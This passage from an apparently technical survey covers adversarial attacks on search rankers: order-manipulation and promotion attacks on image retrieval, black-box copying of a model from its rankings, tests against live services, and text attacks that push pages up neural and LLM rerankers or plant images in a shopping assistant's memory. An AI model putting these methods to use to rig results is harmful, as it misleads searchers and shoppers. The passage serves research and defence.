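This chain contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 inequalities between pairs, which makes 10 for five candidates and 300 for 25. Each becomes a hinge, as in the promotion attacks, and the relative order loss is their sum:

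$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; d(q',c_i) - d(q',c_j)\bigr)$$

If A, B and C lie at distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and the wanted order is C, B, A, the hinges are 0.2 for C and B, 0.3 for C and A, and 0.1 for B and A, so the loss is 0.6. The inequalities between neighbours in the wanted order imply all the others, so *k* − 1 hinges would be enough to define success. When the loss includes all the pairs, an item many places out of position adds to it many times.

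This loss depends only on the chosen candidates, so it can reach zero when all of them have dropped thousands of places. The attacks of the earlier sections had the opposite blind spot. Take a list of five in which the attacker wants C, B, A, and let a dash stand for any other item:

| List | Average rank of A, B and C | Wanted order |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A, –, – | 2 | yes |
| A, B, C, –, – | 2 | no, reversed |
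| –, –, C, B, A | 4 | yes |
| –, –, A, B, C | 4 | no, reversed |

Since every combination occurs, neither goal implies the other. An attacker who wants both has to add them up, and Zhou and colleagues do this with the promotion loss, applied to the chosen candidates:

$$L = L_{\text{order}} + \xi\,L_{\text{promote}}$$

The second term, with weight ξ, keeps the candidates high enough in the list for a shopper to see them. A list can meet either goal, both or neither, but the two goals can still conflict for a given query image.

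PGD starts from the clean image here. A random starting point helps some of the attacks that only move the query away, but here it would push the chosen candidates down the list before the attack began.

### Partial success and Kendall's tau

An attack may get most of an order right, so Zhou and colleagues report Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two orders. A pair of candidates is concordant if it appears in the wanted order and discordant if it doesn't. Then

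$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{k(k-1)/2}$$

Tau (τ) is the share of pairs in the wanted order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 if the order is exactly as wanted and −1 if it is reversed. The two shares add up to 1, so the share of pairs in the wanted order is (τ + 1)/2. A τ of 0.286 means that 64.3% of the pairs are in the wanted order. The target orders in the experiments are random, so before any attack, half of the pairs are in the wanted order and τ is 0, on average.

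The loss can be close to zero even when tau is low. Suppose the attack on A, B and C moves the query until their distances are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51. The loss has dropped from 0.6 to 0.03, but only one of the three pairs is in the right order, so tau is −0.33. Because the hinges have no margin, the attacker can remove nearly all of the loss by making the distances almost equal, even if their order is wrong.

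### Which orders exist?

Some orders are impossible for any query. Put three candidates on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3. A query is closer to A than to B if it lies to the left of their midpoint, 0.5. The other two midpoints are 1.5 for A and C and 2 for B and C. The three midpoints cut the line into four pieces, each with its own order:

| Query position | Order |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | A, B, C |
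| 0.5 to 1.5 | B, A, C |
| 1.5 to 2 | B, C, A |
| above 2 | C, B, A |

The two missing orders are those with B last. Moving the query off the line doesn't produce them, because it adds the same amount to all three squared distances.

In a plane, the perpendicular bisector of two candidates takes the place of the midpoint. Four candidates have six bisectors, and each region between these lines corresponds to one order. Six lines in general position would make 22 regions (1, plus 6 lines, plus 15 crossings). But the three bisectors of any triangle of candidates meet at a single point, the centre of the circle through its corners. This merges three crossings into one and removes one region for each of the four triangles, so only 18 of the 24 conceivable orders can occur.

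If one of the four candidates lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the six missing orders are those that put it last. Kamiya and Takemura (2002) prove in *Characterization of Rankings Generated by Linear Discriminant Analysis* that, in any number of dimensions, no query can rank a candidate last if it lies within the shape spanned by the others. A candidate that lies deep enough inside can't be second to last either. If the four candidates form a convex quadrilateral instead, each can come last, but six other orders are missing.

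The general count comes from research on elections, where voters rank politicians by how close they are in opinion. Good and Tideman published it in *Stirling numbers and a geometric structure from voting theory* (1977). Smith (2014) rediscovered it and gives a simple rule for extending it. A fifth candidate in the plane adds four bisectors, and each cuts 7 of the old regions in two, the same as the number of orders of four points on a line. The total is 18 + 4 × 7 = 46, out of 120 conceivable orders. For ten candidates in a plane, the total is only 916 out of 3,628,800.

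### More dimensions, and embeddings of length one

The restrictions disappear once there are enough dimensions. Kamiya and Takemura prove that if *k* candidates are in general position in a space of at least *k* − 1 dimensions, some query can produce any given order. The steps from each candidate to the next then point in independent directions, so a query can satisfy each inequality separately. For 25 candidates, 24 dimensions are enough, and the ResNet-18 that Zhou and colleagues attacked outputs 512 numbers without its last layer.

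Many systems scale every embedding to length one, which changes the count. All candidates then lie on a sphere, and every bisector passes through its centre. In two dimensions, the six bisectors of four candidates become six lines through one point, which make 12 regions instead of 18. The orders come in reversed pairs, because moving the query to the opposite side of the sphere reverses the list. For five candidates, the numbers of possible orders are:

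| Dimensions | Embeddings of any length | Embeddings of length one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 20 |
| 3 | 96 | 72 |
| 4 or more | 120 | 120 |

Scaling the points onto a sphere leaves the threshold at *k* − 1 dimensions, so it doesn't change the count in a space of hundreds of dimensions. It does rule out the example of three points on a line, since a line meets a sphere in at most two points.

Even when an order is possible, the query may have to move a long way to produce it. Suppose embeddings can have any length and A, B and C are almost in line, at (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0). All six orders are possible, but the bisectors meet at (0, −4.95), and B comes last only beyond that point. The query would have to move about five units, although B is only about one unit from its neighbours. By then, other items in the database are likely to be closer to the query than any of the three. On a sphere,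 if three candidates are evenly spaced along an arc of a great circle, the query must be more than 90 degrees from the middle one to rank it last.

The candidates' scores also must fit within a small range. If embeddings have length one, two candidates' cosine similarities to a query can't differ by more than the distance between the candidates' embeddings. If 25 candidates all lie within 0.3 of each other, the 24 gaps between neighbours in the list average at most 0.0125. A slight change to the image could then undo part of the order.

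### From a suitable vector to a suitable image

Even if a nearby vector gives the desired order, the attacker still needs an image within the budget that the network maps to that vector. Recent work on the limits of embedding search helps separate these two conditions, although it concerns ordinary queries rather than attacks.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study sets instead of orders. They ask how many dimensions a system needs if some query must be able to return any *k* of its *n* documents as the top *k*. They require the similarity of every returned document to exceed that of every other document by at least 2γ, and prove that the number of dimensions *D* must satisfy

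$$D \ge \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof shows that the query vectors for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit on a sphere. With a million documents, sets of ten and a gap of 0.2, the system needs at least 52 dimensions.

This bound covers every possible set from the whole database, so it matters to an attacker who wants to put arbitrary items at the top but doesn't restrict one who reorders a few given neighbours. The number of dimensions needed also depends heavily on the required gap. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, point out that without a required gap, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for every set of *k*, however large the database, if the designer can place the documents freely. They consider such an arrangement too brittle to be useful, since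 changing a few pixels could alter the results. No matter how many dimensions a system has, the largest gap it can guarantee for all sets shrinks roughly as 1/√*k*.

Trained models fall well short of these geometric limits. Weller and colleagues built a small test with 46 documents, in which the correct answer to each query is a particular pair. They could satisfy all the queries in 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly. But leading text encoders with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions missed some of the correct documents even when returning 20 of the 46.

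Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured the gap on 20 datasets. They kept the stored embeddings fixed and computed a vector for each query that ranks the right documents above the wrong ones as far as possible. These vectors found at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all the datasets, while trained encoders' vectors for the same queries rarely found more than 50%.

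The comparison with an attack is loose, because an encoder must handle queries it has never seen, while an attacker can optimise one image for one goal. But an attacker who has the candidates' embeddings could use the same method to find out, before changing any pixels, whether any query vector produces the desired order and how far it is from the current one.

### Results with full access to the model

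Zhou and colleagues attacked a small network on Fashion-MNIST and the ResNet-18 on Stanford Online Products. For each of 10,000 random queries, they chose a random target order for the top *k* results, then ran 24 PGD steps of one level each. With five candidates on Fashion-MNIST, tau reached 0.286 with a budget of 2 levels and 0.599 with 16, which means the attack put 64% and 80% of the pairs in the target order.

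The table shows tau and the candidates' mean rank for the largest budget, 16 levels, with and without the visibility term. Zhou and colleagues count first place as 0, so the mean ranks before the attack are 2, 4.5 and 12 for the three values of *k*.

| Dataset | *k* | Tau, with term | Mean rank | Tau, without term | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.599 | 13.4 | 0.892 | 75.6 |
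| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.399 | 17.4 | 0.507 | 63.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25 | 0.149 | 19.4 | 0.189 | 25.3 |
| Stanford Online Products | 5 | 0.481 | 4.1 | 0.975 | 2,421.9 |
| Stanford Online Products | 10 | 0.398 | 9.6 | 0.832 | 6,021.4 |
| Stanford Online Products | 25 | 0.200 | 25.4 | 0.659 | 3,446.3 |

An attacker can put five products in almost any order if their positions in the full list don't matter. With five candidates, a single wrong pair lowers tau by 0.2, so an average of 0.975 means that at least 87% of the attacks produced exactly the wanted order. But the five products then typically end up thousands of places down the list, where no shopper would look. When the attack must also keep them visible, about 74% of the pairs are in the wanted order, compared with 50% by chance.

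How much the attacker gives up depends on the weight ξ. Zhou and colleagues varied it for five candidates on Stanford Online Products, with a budget of 4 levels:

| Weight ξ | Tau | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.932 | 973.9 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 48.1 |
| 10 | 0.634 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 0.596 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.448 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.165 | 2.9 |

The first row may belong to a smaller budget, because the paper's supplement lists the same mean rank of 973.9 under 2 levels. For 4 levels, it gives a tau of 0.970 and a mean rank of 1,780.1. In both versions, the order is nearly perfect, but the products rank too low for users to see them.

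Zhou and colleagues used a weight of 1,000 for their main results on this dataset, to keep the mean rank below 25 in most experiments. This was stricter than necessary for five candidates. A weight of 100 would have raised tau from 0.448 to 0.596, and the products would have dropped by fewer than three places on average. The main results therefore understate how well an attacker could control the order while keeping the products near the top.

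### Why 25 candidates are so much harder

With 25 candidates on Fashion-MNIST, a tau of 0.149 means about 172 of the 300 pairs are in the right order, compared with 150 by chance. The visibility term accounts for little of this low score, since tau is only 0.189 without it.

Zhou and colleagues blame the tight clustering of embeddings. Images of the same kind of clothing have very similar embeddings, so moving the query's embedding even slightly changes the order of many neighbours. PGD changes every pixel by at least one level per step, the smallest change an image file can store, and may skip the small region where the wanted order holds. They conclude that the query's embedding can't move in finer steps. This holds for their version of PGD, but an attacker could move the embedding less by changing only some of the pixels.

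The optimiser is at least partly responsible. On the same network, with the same budget and no visibility term, a gradient-free search reached a tau of 0.363 for 25 candidates. Better perturbations therefore existed, but PGD did not find them despite having full access to the model. The loss may have contributed, because it can fall towards zero while many pairs are still in the wrong order.

A perturbation that produces the order an attacker wants works only on the network it was computed for. In a test with five candidates on Fashion-MNIST and a budget of 4 levels, tau was between 0.268 and 0.412 on the original networks. On other networks it was between −0.014 and 0.020, no better than chance, even when the second network differed only in its random starting weights.

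## What if the attacker sees only the returned list?

Perturbations that force a particular order don't transfer from one network to another, so an attacker without the model's weights has to learn from the target system's outputs. A search service's outputs reveal less than those of many classifiers. A black-box classifier often returns a confidence score for each class, and these scores change with small changes to the image. The attacker can add a faint random pattern, see whether the score rises or falls, and estimate the gradient from many such trials.

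Li and colleagues point out that a ranked list offers little guidance of this kind. Zhou and colleagues add that services rarely show similarity scores, return only the first *N* results and may block a user who sends too many searches. Suppose the lamp search shows only two results. As the query rotates towards B, the output stays A, B for 27 degrees, then becomes B, A, and D replaces A only at 53 degrees. D overtakes C much earlier, at 18 degrees, but the attacker can't see it. Most small changes to the image don't change the output, so the estimated gradient is zero.

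Attackers face a similar problem when a classifier returns only a label, and researchers have developed decision-based attacks for that case. These attacks start from an image that already succeeds, such as an unrelated picture, and move it towards the original for as long as it keeps succeeding. They also work on lists, but they can need thousands of searches for a single image.

### Copying the model from its rankings

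To avoid a separate search for each image, Li and colleagues collect the target model's rankings and train a copy to reproduce them, a method they call rank distillation. They then compute their universal perturbation on the copy and use it against the target.

Because a full list has too many pairs, training has two stages. The first divides each list into bins by position and draws one image from each bin. With 6,400 images and 64 bins, for example, this leaves 2,016 pairs instead of about 20 million. The second stage repeats the training on the top *k* results, with a smaller margin and learning rate. If *r*ᵢₘ is the image that the target placed *m*th for query *q*ᵢ in the sample, the copy lowers

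$$L = \sum_i \sum_{m<n} \lambda_m \max\bigl(0,\; d(q_i, r_{im}) - d(q_i, r_{in}) + \beta\bigr)$$

where *d* is the distance in the copy's own embedding space. Each term is zero once the higher-placed image is closer by the margin β, which also stops the copy from mapping every image to one point. The weight λₘ makes the top of the list count more. (The paper prints *m* > *n* under the sum. With positions counted from the top, that would teach the copy to reverse every list.)

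The table gives mean dropping rates, the average share of the retrieval scores that the perturbation removed. ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs.

| Model used to compute the perturbation | Target: AlexNet, GeM | Target: VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, random weights | 5.53% | 1.66% |
| Same network, trained on ImageNet | 32.98% | 28.85% |
| Copy trained on the target's rankings | 39.72% | 44.68% |
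| The target itself | 56.88% | 63.72% |

The copy helps by about 7 points on one target and 16 on the other. But a public ImageNet model already achieves about half of what full access does, probably because Li and colleagues had fine-tuned all their retrieval models from ImageNet weights. For transfer, a shared network mattered more here than a shared task. Perturbations from retrieval models built on other networks removed only 11% to 22% of the scores of VGG-16 with GeM, less than those from the ImageNet model. Perturbations transferred well between models that share a network and differ only in pooling, with rates of 35% to 68%.

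The method also requires the attacker to know the target's architecture and, for the first stage, to see results from far down the list. A service that shows 50 results returns enough for only the second stage. In text retrieval, *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) describes a way to train a copy from the top results alone.

### Measuring how much of the list has changed

In 2021, a different team, Li, Li and colleagues, in *QAIR*, combined a copy with feedback from the target. Their attacker wants none of the first *K* results for the clean query to appear among the first *K* for the perturbed one. This goal needs no labels, which suits an attacker who can't tell which results are true matches. But it is either met or not met, so it gives no direction. They replace it with a loss that falls gradually:

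$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \omega_i \varphi_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i} - 1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} (2^{K-j} - 1)}$$

Here ωᵢ is the weight of place *i*, based on the gains in NDCG. If the image that was in place *i* is now in place *j*, then φᵢ is ωⱼ, and if the image has gone, φᵢ is 0. With *K* = 3, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For a clean list of A, B, C, with a dash for any new image, the loss is:

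| New list | Original results left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0.625 |
| A, –, – | 1 | 0.563 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.063 |
| C, –, – | 1 | 0 |
| –, –, – | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the last place no weight, so the loss is zero in the fourth row even though C is still there. Counting the original results would give the second and fourth lists the same score, although A was the best match and C the weakest of the three. With *K* = 16, the value in the main tests, the first place has half of the total weight and the first four places have 94%, so the attack works mainly on the first few results.

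An image has so many pixels that random changes rarely help, so the attacker trains a copy of the target model and uses it to choose the direction of each change. To collect training data, the attacker searches the target with one image, uses some of the results as new queries, and repeats this for 1,111 searches in all. The attacker then finds a change by attacking the copy and checks the target's list to see whether the loss falls. If the loss stays the same, the attacker tries a larger change next time, which helps when small changes do not alter the list.

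*QAIR* reports success rates within a budget of about 13 levels. QAIR could use up to 200 searches per image and the three decision-based attacks up to 10,000. The table shows the decision-based attack that did best on each dataset:

| Photographs | QAIR, success | Mean searches | Decision-based, success | Mean searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 69% | 93 | 4% | 9,708 |
| Stanford Online Products | 90.4% | 35 | 42.0% | 5,888 |
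| Clothes | 91.6% | 35 | 94.8% | 3,017 |

The means exclude the 1,111 searches used for the copy, which all the attacked images share. The decision-based attacks usually replaced the top results, but most of their perturbations were still over the budget when the attacks ran out of searches.

Copying the target accounts for only a small part of QAIR's advantage. On the bird photographs, an attack using random directions and a simple count of surviving results succeeded 1% of the time. Taking directions from a public ImageNet model raised this to 32%, and taking them from the copy raised it to 37%. Replacing the count with the weighted loss then raised it to 69%. On the other two datasets, using the copy instead of the public model also added only 2 to 6 points.

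Feedback from the target also helped less than one would expect from the success rates. On the birds, the best attack using transfer alone cut R@1 from 61% to 20%, and QAIR cut it to 16%, a difference of four images among the 100 tested. Allowing 1,000 searches instead of 200 raised the success rate only from 69% to 73%.

An attack can also count as successful without doing any harm. The bird collection has about 59 photographs of each species, so an attack can replace all of the first 16 results with other pictures of the correct species. The QAIR paper acknowledges this failure and shows an example.

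### Scoring an order when items can disappear

An attacker who wants particular items in a particular order needs a different score. Zhou and colleagues adapt Kendall's tau, which is undefined when some items are missing. Their short-range ranking correlation scores each pair of items +1 if both are visible and in the wanted order, and −1 if they are in the wrong order or either is missing, then averages over all pairs.

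Suppose the attacker wants the order C, B, A and the service shows five results. If it returns C, –, A, –, –, the pair of C and A scores +1, but both pairs that include B score −1, so the correlation is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. If B had stayed on the page in last place, only the pair of B and A would be wrong, and the correlation would be +0.33. Losing an item therefore lowers the correlation more than misplacing it, which serves the same purpose as the separate visibility term in the white-box loss. By contrast, *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026), an attack on text retrieval that tries to remove the original results, gives a missing item a score of zero, which is the best outcome for that attacker.

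Zhou and colleagues used several gradient-free optimisers to raise this correlation, allowing 1,000 searches per image. Two of the best, NES and SPSA, estimate a gradient from random trial perturbations, which they draw differently. For the product photographs, Zhou and colleagues optimised a coarse 32-by-32 pattern and enlarged it to fit the image, which cut the number of values to optimise from 150,528 to 3,072. Without this step, the NES score with 50 visible results and a budget of 4 levels fell from 0.283 to 0.192.

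The table gives the results for five candidates on Stanford Online Products:

| Optimiser and visible results | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, whole list | 0.254 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| NES, first 50 | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| NES, first 5 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| SPSA, first 50 | 0.241 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.303 |

When the whole list is visible, a larger budget lets NES put more pairs in order. But it also moves the query farther, and the candidates' mean rank goes from 3.4 at 2 levels to 1,278.7 at 16. With only 50 results visible, most of these candidates would be missing from the list, and every pair that includes a missing candidate scores −1. Once all five are missing, nearby query images also score −1, so the estimated gradient is zero and gives no direction for bringing the candidates back. This is another reason for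 Zhou and colleagues to start from the clean image.

The decline is a failure of the optimiser, as it was in the demotion attack on car photographs. SPSA largely avoided it, with its candidates dropping much less far.

On the simpler images of Fashion-MNIST, losing access to the model made little difference to the attack. With five candidates and 4 levels, NES scored 0.426 using only the first 50 results, while PGD scored 0.412 with full access. On the product photographs, PGD did much better, scoring 0.448 to NES's 0.283.

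### Tests on commercial services

Researchers ran a few of these attacks on live services between about 2019 and 2021. The services have changed since then, so the results describe only how they behaved at the time.

Li and colleagues added their universal perturbation to 100 photographs of buildings and searched with them on Google Images. On average, 62.85% of the results for the clean photograph were missing from the new list. They did not report the same figure for random noise of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the attack.

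*QAIR* reports a 98% success rate on Bing Visual Search for 1,000 photographs, with 33 searches on average. The perturbation budget was about 25 levels, twice that of the laboratory tests. An attack again counted as successful if the old results disappeared, even if the new ones were also correct. *QAIR* warns that frequent updates to Bing could make some of the perturbed images ineffective within days.

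Zhou and colleagues tested the order attack on JD SnapShop, a shopping search that returned 50 products. With 100 searches per image, the mean correlation over 204 attempts was 0.390 for five products, so about 70% of pairs were visible and in the wanted order. Individual attempts ranged from −0.6 to 1. The mean was 0.187 for ten products and 0.039 for 25. As in the laboratory, larger perturbations tended to push the chosen products off the page. The service also returned similarity scores, which Zhou and colleagues ignored to make the test harder. An attacker who used them might have done better.

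Some image search engines look for copies of a picture by comparing perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that barely change when someone resizes or compresses the image. *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) attacks these hashes and reports high success against TinEye and Bing, and moderate success against Google and Yandex. *Robustness of Reverse Image Search Engines in the Era of AI-generated Media* (2025) examines more recent services, using ordinary image edits and generative AI rather than adversarial perturbations.

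### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Many recent attacks compute a perturbation on public models and rely on it transferring to the target, without ever querying the target. Transfer seems to work best when the attacker only wants the search to fail. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) measures how much mAP pedestrian search loses on models the attacker has not seen. In one of its comparisons, the mis-ranking attack of Wang and colleagues removed 68.7% of mAP across three models trained on other datasets, and PDCL-Attack removed 88.3%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) still uses a label objective, which it applies to pedestrian queries with predicted labels, and measures the damage by R@1 and mAP. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for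 Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) measures attacks by the errors they cause in a robot's estimated position.

Other attacks try to break the match between photographs and captions. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports how often such attacks remove every correct caption from the first 1, 5 or 10 results. For SGA, an older attack computed on the model ALBEF, the rates on ALBEF itself were all above 99%. On a version of CLIP they were 36.69%, 19.83% and 12.40%, so even when the attack removed the correct captions from first place, one often stayed in the top ten.

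Part of any perturbation exploits quirks of the model used to compute it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) estimates this part by computing a second gradient on an image with almost no content, made by adding a little noise to an average image. It then reduces the component that the two gradients share. Moderate correction improved transfer, but too much removed useful parts of the perturbation. An attacker can also target several models together. *Medusa* (2025), which attacks medical image and text retrieval, combines medical models with general ones. Zhang and colleagues found that groups of models worked better than single models for their attack on many queries at once.

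Attackers who want particular results face a harder transfer problem. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) tries to raise a chosen video's rank in text searches. Perturbations computed on one of its models fitted that model so closely that, on two others, they made the videos less visible than they were without an attack. *DiffHash* (2025), which targets image retrieval systems that compare short binary codes, had more success in making a query return images like a chosen target. It guides the perturbation with a text description of the target instead of only a label, and it transferred better than earlier methods to all five networks tested.

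A third group of attacks changes what the system stores or learns from. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) trains a copy of the target system by querying it, then adds poisoned images to the training data so that certain unaltered queries return malicious results. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. *Vis-Poison* (2026) alters what a stored picture shows instead of fitting a perturbation to a model, which avoids the transfer problem.

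*Visual Inception* (2026) plants images in the memory of a shopping assistant so that it retrieves them later. Perturbations computed on several public models succeeded 71.3% of the time without any searches, while an attack that made 1,000 searches and received the exact similarity score each time succeeded 58.3% of the time. *QAIR*'s results on birds also suggest that a good substitute model can account for most of an attack's success.

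## What changes when text is ranked, or a language model does the ranking?

Most of the attacks so far changed pixels, which an attacker can make slightly lighter or darker. Words don't allow such small steps, because no word lies one percent of the way from "cheap" to "inexpensive". Text search also uses rankers that do more than compare embeddings:

| Ranker | What it reads at one time | What it produces |
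|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | the query or one document | an embedding, which the system compares with others |
| Cross-encoder | the query and one document | a relevance score for that document |
| Listwise language model | the query and several documents | an order |

Cross-encoders and listwise language models have to run again for every query, so search systems use them to re-rank a shortlist of perhaps 100 or 1,000 documents found by a method that needs less compute. The attacker is typically someone who can edit one web page and wants it to reach rank *k* or better for a given query.

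### Choosing words with a gradient

A language model turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a vector before doing anything else. An attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient *g* of a loss with respect to one token's vector *v*. Replacing that token with another, whose vector is *w*, changes the loss by roughly

$$g^\top (w - v)$$

A new word is a large step, so this estimate can be wrong. Attackers therefore use it only to shortlist edits, then run the model on each one and keep the best.

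The budget limits how many words the attacker changes or adds, how far the meaning may drift, or both. It is a weaker safeguard than a pixel budget. Changing every pixel in a photo of a lamp by one level still leaves a photo of the same lamp, but adding a few words to a page can make it more relevant to the query, in which case it should rank higher. PRADA, a 2022 attack that many later studies use for comparison, replaces words with near-synonyms to keep the meaning close to the original.

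### Reaching the shortlist of an embedding model

When an embedding model ranks pages, an attacker promotes a page the same way they would promote a photograph, by raising the cosine similarity between its embedding and the query's.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, do this without access to the model. Like QAIR, they collect search results from the model and train a copy on them. They then group the collected documents into clusters and append a document from the centre of one cluster to the page they want to promote. Finally, they replace words with synonyms to lower

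$$L = 0.4\,\lVert f(d') - c\rVert^2 + 0.6\,\bigl(1 - \cos(f(d'), f(q))\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the copy's embedding, *d′* is the edited page and *c* is the embedding of the appended document. The first term keeps the combined text close to the appended document, and the second brings it closer to the query. (The paper picks the synonyms with the largest inner product with the gradient, which would raise this loss. The sign should be reversed.)

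The table shows how many pages reached the first ten results for 300 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web text and Bing searches:

| Starting rank | Appended document only | Synonyms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | 27.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| 201–1,000 | 15.8% | 32.8% | 51.9% |
| below 1,000 | 4.5% | 15.6% | 34.9% |

For pages that start far down the ranking, appending text and then substituting synonyms raises the rank by more than the sum of their separate effects. The appended text brings the page into the right region, so the synonyms have less distance to cover.

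Wei and colleagues allow a large change, a whole appended document, and do not require it to go unnoticed. The attack's success also depends on the limit on synonyms. In a test on shorter passages, raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of passages that reached the first 1,000 results from 64.7% to 38.4%.

Wei and colleagues passed the shortlist of 100 results to a second model, which re-ranks them by reading the query and each document together. Promoted pages from the easiest group then ranked 63.5 on average, and 40.1% of them were in the top half, compared with 50% in a random order. For the hardest group, the average rank was 89.7. These figures suggest that the re-ranker undid most of the attack's effect, although Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective against it.

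Demotion is easier in this respect, because a page that misses the shortlist never reaches the second model. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to hide a document by adding ten tokens, without knowing the query, the model or the rest of the database. The attack can't compare the document with its competitors, so its objective is to lower the document's similarity to queries that a language model has made up for it. It also edits these queries to make them more similar to the document, so that the ten tokens have to lower the similarity even for the closest query it can find.

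The attack targeted every relevant document in four collections. On Qwen1.5-7B, the most vulnerable of seven retrievers, the share of relevant documents in the first 50 results fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. On the most resistant, it fell from 33.3% to 32.9%. Qwen1.5-7B belongs to the same family as the model Li and colleagues used to compute the tokens, which may explain part of its larger drop. Adding more tokens made little difference.

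### One word against a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder doesn't compute a separate embedding for the document that the attacker could move towards the query, so the attacker works with the score *s*(*q*, *d*) instead. *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of promotion loss as the attacks on images, with scores in place of distances and an added margin. For a single query, lowering this loss again amounts to raising the document's own score.

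Karmakar and colleagues insert or substitute a single word in the document. They choose the word whose vector is closest to the average of the query's word vectors. The simplest version of the attack puts this word at the start of the document, and another substitutes it for the most similar word already there. The strongest version requires full access to the model. It finds the 20 positions where the loss is most sensitive, tries the word at each one and keeps the edited document with the highest score.

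They tested two rankers on a web search benchmark with 43 queries, re-ranking the first 100 results of a keyword search for each. PRADA also had full access to the models:

| Attack | BERT: success | BERT: mean rise | monoT5: success | monoT5: mean rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word at the start | 56.6% | 8.2 places | 57.5% | 9.2 places |
| Word replaces a similar one | 38.1% | 4.6 places | 53.8% | 7.5 places |
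| Word at the best position | 91.0% | 13.0 places | 65.2% | 11.8 places |
| PRADA | 96.7% | 17.8 places | 69.8% | 11.6 places |

PRADA changed 12.3% of a document's tokens on BERT and 9.7% on monoT5, while the strongest one-word attack changed about 1.5% and 1.2%, respectively. On monoT5, the one-word attack had about as much effect as PRADA.

Success here means any rise, even by one place. Success was most common for documents that started between about ranks 40 and 80. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that the highest-ranked documents already have nearly the maximum score and that the lowest-ranked are too far from the query for one word to help. A rise of 13 places from rank 40 leaves a document off the first page, but it could matter if a later stage keeps only the top 30. The researchers didn't test a randomly chosen word, so we can't tell how much of the success depends on choosing the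 right one.

### A text generator trained on a ranker's feedback

*Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder goal, reaching the first ten results. Its attack, CRAFT, adds a sentence of about 20 tokens and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. The sentence must not answer the query, but it must contain at least five terms related to the query. CRAFT is therefore, to some extent, a fluent version of the old trick of stuffing a page with keywords.

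CRAFT trains a language model, the generator, to write these sentences. To produce training examples, a general-purpose model reads the top five results for a query and proposes sentences to add to a document. The attack inserts each sentence at several positions, uses a cross-encoder to compute the document's new rank, and returns the best attempts to the general-purpose model for up to five rounds of revision. The generator is then trained on the most successful sentences from 800 queries. In a last stage, it is trained on pairs of sentences to prefer one that reached the top ten over one that narrowly failed. For documents starting at ranks 51 to 100, this stage raised the share reaching the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

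The table shows the stronger of two CRAFT generators on 200 new queries. MiniLM is the cross-encoder that supplied the feedback, and the starting ranks are also MiniLM's:

| Ranker | Type | Any rise, from 51–100 | First ten, from 51–100 | First ten, from 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | cross-encoder | 99.4% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa | cross-encoder | 97.6% | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| ELECTRA | cross-encoder | 97.7% | 43.1% | 17.0% |
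| Qwen3-Embedding | embedding model | 98.5% | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | listwise language model | 88.7% | 19.0% | 5.6% |

Nearly every document rose, but fewer than half reached the top ten. The gap was even wider for PRADA, which raised 59.8% of the documents on MiniLM but brought only 1.2% into the top ten. So a success rate that counts any rise, like the one in the one-word study, shows little about whether a searcher would see the document.

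The sentences worked almost as well on other cross-encoders, unlike the image perturbations that failed on a second network. They contain topical words that any text ranker should respond to. Bigdeli and colleagues write that the trained generator needs no further access to the ranker, but their procedure for using it still ranks every variant with a ranker and keeps the best one.

They attribute the lower figures for RankZephyr to the greater robustness of language models. RankZephyr's handling of long lists may also contribute. It ranks a window of 20 documents at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places each time. To reach the top, a document from the bottom has to finish in the upper half of one window after another, so a single failure can stop it.

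### The objective when no document has its own score

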